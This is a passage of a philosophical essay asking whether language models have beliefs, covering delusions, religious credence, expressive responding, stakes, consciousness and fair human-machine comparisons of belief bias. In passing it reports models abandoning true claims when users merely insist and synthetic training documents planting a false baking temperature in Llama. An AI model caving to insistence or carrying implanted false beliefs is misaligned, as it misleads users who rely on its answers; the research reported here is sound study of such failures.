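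The representationalist's answer resolves the critic's dilemma, but only if the critic gives up the demand for an identified state. Indirect evidence must then count for machines too, but each kind of machine needs its own evidence because a language model doesn't resemble a human brain in the ways human brains resemble each other. For Llama's claim about cakes, that evidence includes the oven code, the bakery estimates and the arguments it withstood, as well as the probes. Researchers also know which documents taught the model the claim and can retrain it without them, which nobody can do with a baker who believes cakes should be baked at 350 °F.

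## Does belief require answering to evidence, having something at stake, or being conscious?

A baker who believes that cakes need to bake at 350 °F would presumably reconsider if cake after cake came out raw. She would also lose customers, and she would feel surprised when she cut into the first one. Some philosophers think that to believe anything, one must answer to evidence, as she does. Others think one must have something to lose by being wrong, and others that one must be conscious.

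### The aim of belief

The slogan that belief aims at truth means that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, while there may be nothing wrong with a false imagining. An office worker who believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes him more confident, but he could imagine the same thing without making one. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Are Language Models Rational?* to explain the slogan.

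Some people doubt that belief has a standard of its own. On this sceptical view, truth matters only because people happen to want it, whether to catch a train or, like a historian studying 1848, for its own sake. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman contrasts this view with two others. On "mere constitutivist" accounts, belief has a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, much as the rules of chess define a correct move without giving anyone a reason to play. Normativists think the norm has more authority than that. She argues that if either of these two accounts is right, the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs.

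Hofweber and colleagues also think that belief has truth as its standard, but they are more open to the idea that chatbots have beliefs. They agree that a model fresh from pretraining probably has none. Its inner states are there to help it match the training text, so a state that misrepresents the world isn't defective if it makes the text easier to predict. A picture of the world that is slightly wrong but simpler than the truth might even help most.

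Posttraining can also give a model's states the function of representing the world truthfully, because raters can reward truthful answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière used this point to explain how the states could be about the world. Hofweber and colleagues assume that they are, and ask why they should count as beliefs rather than something more like imaginings. They think the states could also gain this function if the model were connected to a camera, or trained on text that developers had chosen because it was true, but not if the text were true only by luck.

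Their answer also affects whether a model can be faulted for inconsistency. They call a toaster arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she fails to meet standards that do apply. A model that only has to match internet text has no reason to be consistent, since the text isn't, while people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Once training has made truth part of a model's job, contradictory states can't all be doing that job, so the standard of consistency applies to the model too. On this view, Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been irrational when it gave two elements the same atomic number. The contradiction alone therefore doesn't show that it had no beliefs, though it doesn't prove that it had any.

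The disagreement with Hernandez Flowerman may be about what it takes for a norm to apply to something. A heart has the function of pumping blood and can fail at it without recognising any standard, and Hofweber and colleagues rely on a function of this kind. A stricter view would require the believer to recognise the standard and hold itself to it. Leighton (2025) makes a similar distinction about language use, arguing that models are highly sensitive to norms but not responsible to them. If belief required that sort of responsibility, models would not have beliefs, but neither would a two-year-old who thinks the ball is under the bed. Some philosophers reject the idea that norms are part of what belief is. Schnurr's *The Unruly Mind* (2017) examines four versions of this idea and argues against it.

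### Delusions

People can break a norm, so even normativists don't think that believers always follow the evidence. But the philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2020 that believers must be able to follow it. She reasons that people ought to revise a belief when they meet strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. She concludes that if someone is unable to revise a state of mind, that state isn't a belief.

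Clinical delusions are the hardest test of this conclusion. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse, and the supposed impostor can rarely persuade them otherwise. In 1959 the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at a hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, who each claimed to be Christ, hoping that meeting each other would weaken their delusions. After two years of regular meetings, none of them had been cured. One had explained that the other two weren't alive and that machines inside them were talking.

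Lisa Bortolotti concluded in 2009 that delusions are beliefs, and that belief therefore doesn't require responding to evidence. She pointed out that superstitions and prejudices also survive much contrary evidence, yet people readily call them beliefs. Gregory Currie has suggested instead that delusions are imaginings that the patient mistakes for beliefs. This would explain why some people with Capgras delusion live amicably with the supposed impostor and never look for the real spouse. Currie's view fits less well with the patients who have attacked the supposed impostor.

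Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe another reply, that people can respond to the evidence but something masks this ability. In the same way, a vase packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. Carolina Flores has defended a view of this kind about delusions. In Capgras delusion, part of what masks the ability may be a strange experience. Hadyn Ellis and colleagues found in 1997 that five patients' skin responded no more strongly to familiar faces than to strangers' faces, whereas other people's skin responded more strongly to familiar ones. A man who feels nothing when he looks at his wife keeps getting what seems to him like evidence that she is someone else.

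Any failure to respond to evidence could be attributed to masking. A stone packed in foam doesn't break either, so we need cases where the packing is removed to tell a masked ability from a missing one. Therapists who patiently go through the evidence with their patients do weaken some delusions, though the average effect is modest, so some patients evidently can revise their delusions. If others can't, Helton would have to say that those patients don't believe their delusions, which is hard to accept about a man who moves out of his house to get away from the impostor. It seems more reasonable to require that the believer be able to respond to evidence, but not for every belief. A man with a severe delusion would usually meet this requirement, because he still responds to evidence about other things, such as whether it is raining.

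### Religious credence

In 2014, Neil Van Leeuwen argued that much of what people call religious belief is an attitude separate from factual belief, which he named religious credence. (This is unrelated to credences in the sense of numbers from 0 to 1.) A factual belief guides a person in every setting and tends to give way to contrary evidence, whether the person likes it or not. Religious credence mostly guides people in particular settings, such as a church or a ritual. It is partly voluntary, doesn't yield to evidence in the same way, and helps to mark who belongs to the group. Van Leeuwen compares it to make-believe, in which a child can ride a stick as a horse without forgetting that it is a stick.

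In 2021 Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann reported that people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu tended to use their word for "believe" for religious claims and their word for "think" for matters of fact. This suggests that people draw some distinction between the two, but the choice of word could also reflect how controversial the claims are or how much they matter to the speaker.

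Some religious people act on their convictions well outside church, with terrible consequences. In 1998 Seth Asser and Rita Swan documented 172 American children who had died between 1975 and 1995 after their parents relied on faith healing instead of medicine. With medical care, 140 of them would have had a better than 90% chance of survival. What these parents did is hard to understand unless they took it as fact that prayer would heal their child.

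Van Leeuwen can accept this, because he allows that some people hold factual beliefs with religious content. But if so, the subject of a claim doesn't tell us which attitude someone has towards it. We have to find out whether the claim guides what they do outside religious settings, and how they respond when evidence contradicts it.

### Answers given out of loyalty

Researchers have tried to find out how many people mean what they say about politics. *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* (Schaffner and Luks, 2017) reports a survey of 1,388 American adults, conducted soon after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Participants saw two photographs, one of the crowd at Trump's inauguration and one of the plainly larger crowd at Barack Obama's. Half had to say which inauguration each photograph showed, and the other half only had to say which photograph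 had more people. The table shows how many got each question wrong.

| | Which inauguration? | Which has more people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump voters | 41% | 15% |
| Clinton voters | 8% | 2% |
| Non-voters | 21% | 3% |

People could get the first question wrong by guessing, but anyone who looked at the photographs could answer the second. Schaffner and Luks concluded that the Trump voters who got the second wrong were showing support for him, which political scientists call expressive responding. If about 3% of people would have answered carelessly, as the non-voters' figure suggests, roughly one Trump voter in eight was responding expressively. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern in weaker form.

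These answers are not a counterexample to the view that beliefs must answer to evidence. The people who gave them could presumably see which crowd was bigger and believed what they saw, but didn't say so.

However, not every implausible political claim should be dismissed in this way. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, tested whether people who say fraud decided the 2020 presidential election believe it. They encouraged some people to answer honestly and let people bet on predictions consistent with the claim. They also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many of several statements they agree with, so nobody can tell whether they agreed with the sensitive one. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, although only about half were confident.

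In 2025 Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic figures that the government hadn't yet published. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. People who could earn $2 for a correct prediction spent longer on the questions and looked more things up, so the money had made them try harder. The gap among them was still 0.38, and the difference from 0.44 wasn't statistically significant.

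About 40% of published estimates of expressive responding show no effect, according to Graham. Even when payment narrows a partisan gap, people weren't necessarily lying before. Someone may think first of whatever flatters her party and answer sincerely on that basis. She would be responding to evidence, but to a biased selection of it.

People's behavior can reveal more about their beliefs than another survey. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* mentions a study of Trump supporters in Florida, many of whom repeated his criticism that voting by mail is prone to fraud but kept voting that way. Perhaps they didn't believe the criticism, or perhaps they found voting by mail convenient and trusted their own county.

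### Models that yield too easily

The three men in Ypsilanti held on to their claims whatever anyone told them. Language models tend to have the opposite problem. The models that Sokol and colleagues tested gave up the claim that the Earth is round even though nobody had offered evidence against it. Training can also mislead models. For example, synthetic documents taught Llama the wrong temperature for baking cakes.

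Neither result shows that models can't respond to evidence. A person who had read thousands of textbooks and articles recommending 450 °F would have had good reason to believe them. And when Smolin and Wilder gave models profiles of different patients, the models' estimates of kidney disease risk varied with the profile. Models normally don't retain what they learn in one conversation for the next, but that limits their memory rather than their ability to respond to evidence.

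A fair test would compare how much a model changes its answers when given good evidence with how much it changes them when a user merely insists. If there were no difference, it would be hard to say that the model was trying to get anything right. If insistence worked too often but evidence worked better, the model would be responding as a gullible person does, and we accept that gullible people have beliefs.

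### Nothing to lose

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith agreed, and argued that a thinker must care about the difference between appearance and reality. Mitchell quotes him in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*: "that difference must matter, to it".

The slogan rests on an argument about commitment. To take something to be true is to take a risk, because one has a problem if it turns out to be false. In Haugeland's example, a real chess player won't tolerate a bishop that moves like a knight. She will protest, try to find out what happened, and stop playing if she can't fix it. A program that detects the same move may print an error message, but it has no game to lose in the sense that she has. When the nursing robot goes to the wrong drawer, a patient misses a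 dose and a nurse may get into trouble. The robot's memory was wrong by their standards, but Haugeland and Smith would deny that it was wrong by any standard of the robot's own.

Many human beliefs have no stakes either. Hardly anyone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be worse off if he had died elsewhere. A woman on her deathbed who overhears the result of a football match between two teams she has never followed will believe it. The critic can reply that a believer must have something at stake, but not in every belief. The dying woman has needed to get things right all her life, and she uses the same abilities to take in the football result.

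Some neurological patients are a harder case for the critic. In the 1980s Dominique Laplane and colleagues described people who had lost nearly all drive and emotion after damage to structures deep in the brain. Left alone, they might sit for hours doing nothing and, by their own account, thinking about nothing. But they answered questions sensibly, and some scored normally on intelligence tests. These patients have something to lose, since they could starve if nobody fed them. If belief requires that being wrong matter *to* the believer, though, they come close to failing the condition. Yet it is very hard to deny that such a patient believes he is in hospital.

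Training changes a model's weights in response to its errors, which might give it something at stake, but it isn't obvious that these changes are bad for the model. Developers speak of "reward", but the reward is a number in a calculation, and we can't infer from it whether the model is better off. Natural selection shaped the frog's fly-detecting cells in a somewhat similar way, but the frog also has something at stake because it gets hungry. Once a model's training is over, a false answer usually doesn't change its weights at all. Training can explain why a state counts as mistaken, which is what Hofweber and colleagues need, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the model.

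The demand that a believer have something at stake is easier to defend if it just means having goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which a person believes something if they are inclined to do what would generally get them what they want in a world where that belief and their others were true. By this definition, something with no desires has no beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that researchers disagree about what drives language models have, if any, and that a model that only converses gives them little evidence about this. If a person contradicts herself, we can watch what she does, but we can only observe what such a model says.

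A coding agent has a stronger claim to having something at stake, since it is natural to say that it wants its program to pass the tests. The user set that goal, but people at work often pursue goals set by others too. A critic might insist that the agent doesn't really want anything because it wouldn't feel frustrated if the tests failed. That may be right, but then the agent lacks conscious experience, and the argument is now about consciousness rather than stakes.

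### Beliefs without experience

Suppose a woman says plaid dungarees are hideous and refuses to wear them, but feels a secret delight whenever she sees a pair. Or suppose she feels nothing when she sees them, and just has the experience of hearing a trumpet. Schwitzgebel expects that in either case most people would hesitate to say she believes they are hideous. He takes this as a sign that people's judgements about belief depend on experience as well as behaviour.

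He thinks conscious experiences should count toward whether someone has a belief. A woman whose friend is polite about her new boyfriend will still want to know what the friend is thinking. When people ask what somebody believes, they are asking partly about doubt, surprise, inner speech and the feeling of being sure. His theory therefore counts a being with no experiences as an in-between believer at best.

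The examples of delight and the trumpet support this conclusion less than they seem to, because in both the woman has the wrong experience rather than none. Having no experience at all wouldn't conflict with finding something hideous, as delight does. The relevant comparison is with a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and Schwitzgebel grants that intuitions about whether zombies have beliefs probably differ. His practical argument is better, but it shows that people care about experience, which they could ask about separately from belief. Schwitzgebel also has no strong objection to a theory of belief based on behaviour alone.

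Standing beliefs are the most familiar objection to a consciousness condition. A woman in dreamless sleep isn't aware of anything, but she still believes that her son starts school on Monday. Schwitzgebel's theory allows for this because it requires only a disposition to have certain experiences. If somebody woke her and asked about Monday, the thought would come to mind. The example shows that a believer needn't be conscious at the time, but it doesn't show that something that is never conscious could have beliefs.

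General anaesthesia is a harder case for this answer. During an operation, asking the woman a question can't bring the thought to her mind, but it would be odd to say that she stops believing it and starts again in the recovery room. A dispositionalist can say that the drug masks the disposition, as foam packing masks the fragility of a vase. A representationalist can give the simpler explanation that the information is still in her memory. If that is what makes her a believer while unconscious, it isn't clear why belief should require experience at all.

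Other beliefs may stay unconscious even when people are awake. On the usual explanation of Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, the volunteers who were paid $1 came to see a boring task more favorably because their beliefs conflicted in a way they hadn't noticed. People in choice blindness experiments who defend a choice they never made may also know less about their own opinions than they think.

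Blindsight gives some support to the view that belief requires consciousness. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their field of vision, but when experimenters make them guess what is there, they can do far better than chance. A patient who correctly guesses that a line is vertical will usually say he was only guessing, and he is unlikely to rely on the information unless prompted. He has the information but doesn't seem to believe it, and the reason may be that he has no experience of seeing the line. Another possible reason is that the information doesn't reach the parts of his brain that plan and reason. If it did, and he used it as freely as anything else he knew, the case for calling it a belief would be much stronger, even without the experience.

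John Searle held that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Cases from psychology can't easily refute him or Schwitzgebel, because everyone with unconscious beliefs also has conscious ones. Testing their views would require something that behaves like a believer but has never had any experience. Machines are the obvious candidates, but nobody has shown that any machine that behaves this way lacks experience.

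When Schwitzgebel wrote, scientists and the public mostly agreed that no AI system was yet meaningfully conscious. He expected this agreement to break down soon and not return for a long time. Some researchers think the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, while others think only living things can be conscious. Any proposed test relies on assumptions that one side has good reason to reject. A chatbot's own reports don't help much, because it learned to talk about experience from people who have it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a striking increase in how far people attribute minds to AI systems. This increase may change what people mean by "belief", though it isn't evidence that the systems feel anything. Schwitzgebel suspects that treating consciousness as central to belief "might soon begin to look old-fashioned".

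## Are AI systems held to a stricter standard than people?

People contradict themselves, defend choices they never made and go on using claims they know to be false, and hardly anyone concludes that they have no beliefs. Critics cite similar failings as evidence that language models have none. The obvious reply is the parity argument:

1. A critic says that nothing can have beliefs unless it meets a certain condition, such as never contradicting itself.
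2. People fail the condition.
3. People have beliefs.
4. So something can fail the condition and still have beliefs.
5. So if a machine fails the condition, that doesn't by itself show that it has no beliefs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic must reject a premise or change the condition. Eliminativists reject the third step, but they deny that people have beliefs at all, so their view doesn't set machines apart from people. Most critics would rather weaken the condition, for example from "never" to "rarely", and then we have to ask again whether people meet it.

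The argument removes an objection to machine belief without giving any reason to think that machines believe things. A faulty weather station that reports both rain and clear skies contradicts itself, as people do, but nobody would infer from this that it has beliefs. The argument also works only if people and the machine are inconsistent to a similar degree. If a person contradicts herself once a week and a system does so in every second sentence, the objection to the system still stands.

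A model held to the same standard as people can still lack particular beliefs. If it answers questions about federal housing as randomly as some people do, its answers suggest that, like them, it has no belief on that subject.

### The charge of a double standard

The blog post *Stop Comparing AI to Humans Who Do Not Exist, or Nirvana Fallacy* (2026) objects that critics compare AI with someone who is clear, fair, self-aware and open to correction, and adds, "That person does not exist." The post is mainly about usefulness, and it recommends comparing a chatbot tutor with having no tutor. This is sensible advice for a school, but the comparison doesn't show whether the chatbot believes what it teaches.

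In 2013, Cameron Buckner identified the same bias in research on animals and called it anthropofabulation. People with this bias define a mental ability in human terms and exaggerate how well humans exercise it. Suppose a sceptic says that a chimpanzee doesn't really know what its rival can see, because it only goes by where the rival's head is pointing. People usually go by that too, so the sceptic is comparing the chimpanzee with an imaginary person who perceives other minds directly. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar tests, where researchers might expect near-perfect scores from a neural network while ignoring people's slips.

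Ignoring slips can be reasonable. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, and a competent student who panics performs badly.

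A test-taker can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability. Psychologists look out for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who test language models almost always look out only for the first. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test must mean a missing ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the primatologist Frans de Waal had earlier coined "anthropodenial" for a similar blindness towards animals.

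A good example of a stricter standard for AI systems involves sentences with clauses nested inside one another, which make it hard to match a verb to its subject. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled these sentences better than language models. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got no explanation of the task. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

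The form of the question can matter as much as practice. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence was better, and they checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models often did better on the second test, presumably because a model, like many people, can follow a rule of grammar without being good at answering questions about grammar.

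### Believable conclusions

Someone might argue that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be emeralds. In 1983 Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusions were believable, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

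Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested nearly 1,000 people in the UK and five language models on the same problems. They wrote the problems themselves in case the models had seen published ones in training. Each group of four problems involved the same three things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and covered every combination of valid or invalid reasoning with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. They told both the people and the models to assume that the first two sentences were true and to decide whether the conclusion followed.

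People and all five models did better when belief and logic favoured the same answer. They were especially prone to accept an argument with a believable conclusion, whether or not the argument was valid. Individual problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models. The statistical results in the preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), imply the following accuracy for three of the models, where guessing would score 50%.

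| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

These results are a good reason to hold AI systems and people to the same standard. If having beliefs required keeping what follows from an argument separate from what one already thought, the models in the table would fail, but so would most people.

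Later work found the same bias in other models, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports it in other kinds of logical inference. But the strongest models now show little of it. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100% right when belief and logic agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted. Three other models had gaps of less than two percentage points.

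Llama 3.3 70B still seemed badly biased, scoring 85.3% on problems where belief and logic agreed and 53.6% where they conflicted, but most of that gap probably has another cause. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 problems on which belief and logic "agreed" were invalid arguments. A model could do well on those 82 problems by rejecting nearly everything. Llama accepted only 47% of the valid arguments and about 9% of the invalid ones. A model with those acceptance rates and no belief bias would have scored about 81% and 58%, which accounts for 23 of the 32 points in the gap.

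Poddar and colleagues didn't test people, but the best models of 2025 seem to have been less prone to belief bias than Evans's participants. They ask whether such models are turning into formal logic engines instead of human-like reasoners, which is a fair question about how models reason. But a critic who counted the bias against older models, and now counts its absence against newer ones because people have it, leaves models no way to pass.

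### Abilities that people use unevenly

A critic can reply that a condition on belief requires an ability, such as the ability to notice and resolve contradictions, not perfect performance. People have this ability but use it unevenly, so their lapses don't show that they fail the condition, and the second step of the parity argument is false.

Another of Lampinen and colleagues' tasks, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966, shows why this is plausible. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D but not 7. But if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly choose beer and 16.

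Familiar rules and extra time both helped Lampinen's participants. The slowest 15% got roughly 38% of the realistic problems right, but only about 16% of the arbitrary ones, close to the 17% expected from choosing two cards at random. People can evidently follow this logic in some settings, but only within narrow limits. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the arbitrary problems right.

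If we judge people by their abilities, we must do the same for machines. Models also do better with more time, meaning more steps of computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With few steps it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks". Instructions can have a similar effect. When Nguyen and Salim told models not to check a user's claim, the models became much better at reporting what the user believed.

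Researchers have also looked for unused abilities inside models. Millière and Buckner cite 2025 work by Geonhee Kim and colleagues, who found that a model can form a general mechanism for judging arguments like the one about diamonds, but that the model's knowledge of the world then overrides this mechanism. If this is right, the model's mistakes resemble those of a person who knows how to judge an argument but gets distracted by the conclusion.

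Anyone can explain away a failure by claiming a hidden ability. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that models matched people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used a scrambled alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that the new puzzles required counting through the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool, whereas people could look back at the page. This may be true, but it needs testing. If a model solves the puzzles with a counting tool, then only the counting had held it back. The critics have the better explanation if it still fails.

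### The same answers for different reasons

A critic can object that equal error rates don't put models on a par with people, because the errors may have different causes. Suppose two pupils hand in the same wrong answers to a mathematics test. One misunderstood fractions, and the other copied from her. Their scores are equal, but only the first pupil's answers reflect her own understanding of fractions.

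The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi makes this objection in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources. The ratings were often similar, but he reports that people's reasons referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' reasons reflected patterns in language. He concludes that a model "cannot form beliefs", revise them or check its output against the world.

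The underlying paper, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), makes the more cautious claim that the models it tested may rely on associations between words instead of reasoning from the context. Loru and colleagues had six models judge 2,286 news sites and compared the results with expert ratings. The models agreed with the experts on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites, though two of them also rated about a third of the reliable sites as unreliable. When the models saw only a site's web address, Gemini's agreement with the experts fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. People and models also prioritized different criteria when they followed the same procedure.

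The web addresses are weaker evidence than they seem. People who recognise a newspaper's name can also judge it without opening it, and Quattrociocchi himself includes a source's reputation among the things people use. A model trained on thousands of comments about an outlet has some basis for rating it. The reasons a model gives may not show what caused its rating, but the same is true of people who explain a choice after an experimenter has switched their photographs. The rating experiments also didn't test whether the models could form or revise beliefs.

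But Quattrociocchi is right that similar answers don't prove similar causes, and Lampinen's card task provides direct evidence of a difference. The larger models generally did better than people and made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule, while models more often chose a card the rule didn't apply to, such as the F.

Models may have copied belief bias from text by people who reasoned badly. Or models and people may both have developed it because most of what they encounter is believable, so relying on expectations usually works. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. Copying alone wouldn't disqualify models from having beliefs, since people also learn habits of reasoning from each other.

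Whether a difference in causes matters depends on the condition for belief being applied. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a machine that looks up every sum in a table of memorised answers isn't competent at addition, because it can't handle a new sum. A machine that follows a general method is competent, even if no human uses that method. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing the second machine merely because it works differently from people. A representationalist could therefore reject a model whose answers came from memorised sentences, but not one that used general representations of an unfamiliar kind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have more reason to object to unfamiliar causes, since they define beliefs by the laws of human psychology.

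### Mistakes on easy questions

People tend to make their worst mistakes when a problem is abstract, when they are in a hurry, or when the answer threatens something they care about. Models have failed on questions that look trivial, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave two elements the same atomic number. A critic can argue that the kinds of questions models fail on matter more than the total number of mistakes, because a mind that can complete a difficult proof should be able to solve a riddle.

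Models are making fewer mistakes on easy questions, and it is hard to say how much of the pattern remains in late 2026. Millière and Buckner wrote this year that models able to solve advanced mathematics can still fail on variations of trick questions such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. But the studies they cite for this claim are from 2023 and 2024, before models that reason at length became common. Several models from 2025 were close to perfect on simple logic. The clearest recent failure on an easy question involves what a user believes. Some open-weight models still got that question wrong in 2026, but others hardly ever did, so the failure looks more like a weakness of particular models than a feature of all of them.

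How easy a question is also depends on who is answering. A colour-blind man may fail to pick out a red apple among green ones, which a small child can do, but he still has many beliefs about apples. Similarly, a model that can't count letters may fail because of how it takes in text. The critic's point is stronger when the mistake is about the claim that the model supposedly believes. If a model sometimes denied that Paris is the capital of France when asked directly, its skill at mathematics would not show that it believed Paris is the capital.

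### Reading minds into fluent text

People also have a bias in the models' favour. They are used to treating fluent language as a sign of thought, because until recently only thinkers produced it. Someone who reads a sympathetic answer from a chatbot may credit it with understanding before asking what else could have produced the answer.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives moral judgement as an example. When a person answers moral questions thoughtfully, we usually infer that she understands what is at stake. The same answers from a model are weaker evidence of understanding, because a model can also answer from several incompatible moral points of view. To find out whether it has a view of its own, researchers would have to check whether the same view guides its answers when nobody has prompted it to take a side.

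The two biases don't cancel out, since the same person could be too impressed by a model's conversation and too dismissive of its unfamiliar way of doing arithmetic. Millière and Rathkopf warn against using one bias to correct the other, and quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

### How to run a fair test

Researchers have written a good deal about comparing people with machines, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* reviews several sets of recommendations. For a condition on belief, a fair test could go as follows:

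1. State the condition, and the score that counts as meeting it, before anyone sees the results.
2. Write new questions, so that a model can't have memorised the answers.
3. Give people and machines the same task, instructions and practice, and report any differences that remain. In the card task, for example, Lampinen's participants clicked on one card at a time, while the models had to name both at once.
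4. Collect answers from actual people. They get tired and can't set aside what they know, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, so the design has to allow for this.
5. Remove anything that might be hiding an ability, such as a time limit or an awkward answer format, and test both groups again.
6. Compare the mistakes as well as the scores. If the condition concerns causes, examine the machine's internal activity too.
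7. Apply the same verdict to people and machines.

The sixth step needs care. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret a machine's results. They also distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that is necessary for it. Even if people solve a problem in a certain way, a machine may not have to.

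Nobody seems to have compared people and models under the same pressure on the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain, which models gave up in Sokol and colleagues' study. Suppose a critic says in advance that a believer must keep a basic claim in at least 90% of conversations in which nobody offers evidence against it. Researchers could then have the same persistent partner argue with people and models for the same number of turns, and score both by the same rules. If people kept the claim 95% of the time and a model 60%, the model would have failed a condition that people meet, so nobody could defend it by saying that people fail too. If people kept it only 70% of the time, the critic would have to drop the condition or conclude that people don't reliably believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Lowering the pass mark to 65% after seeing that result, so that people passed and the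 model didn't, would be the double standard that the parity argument is about.
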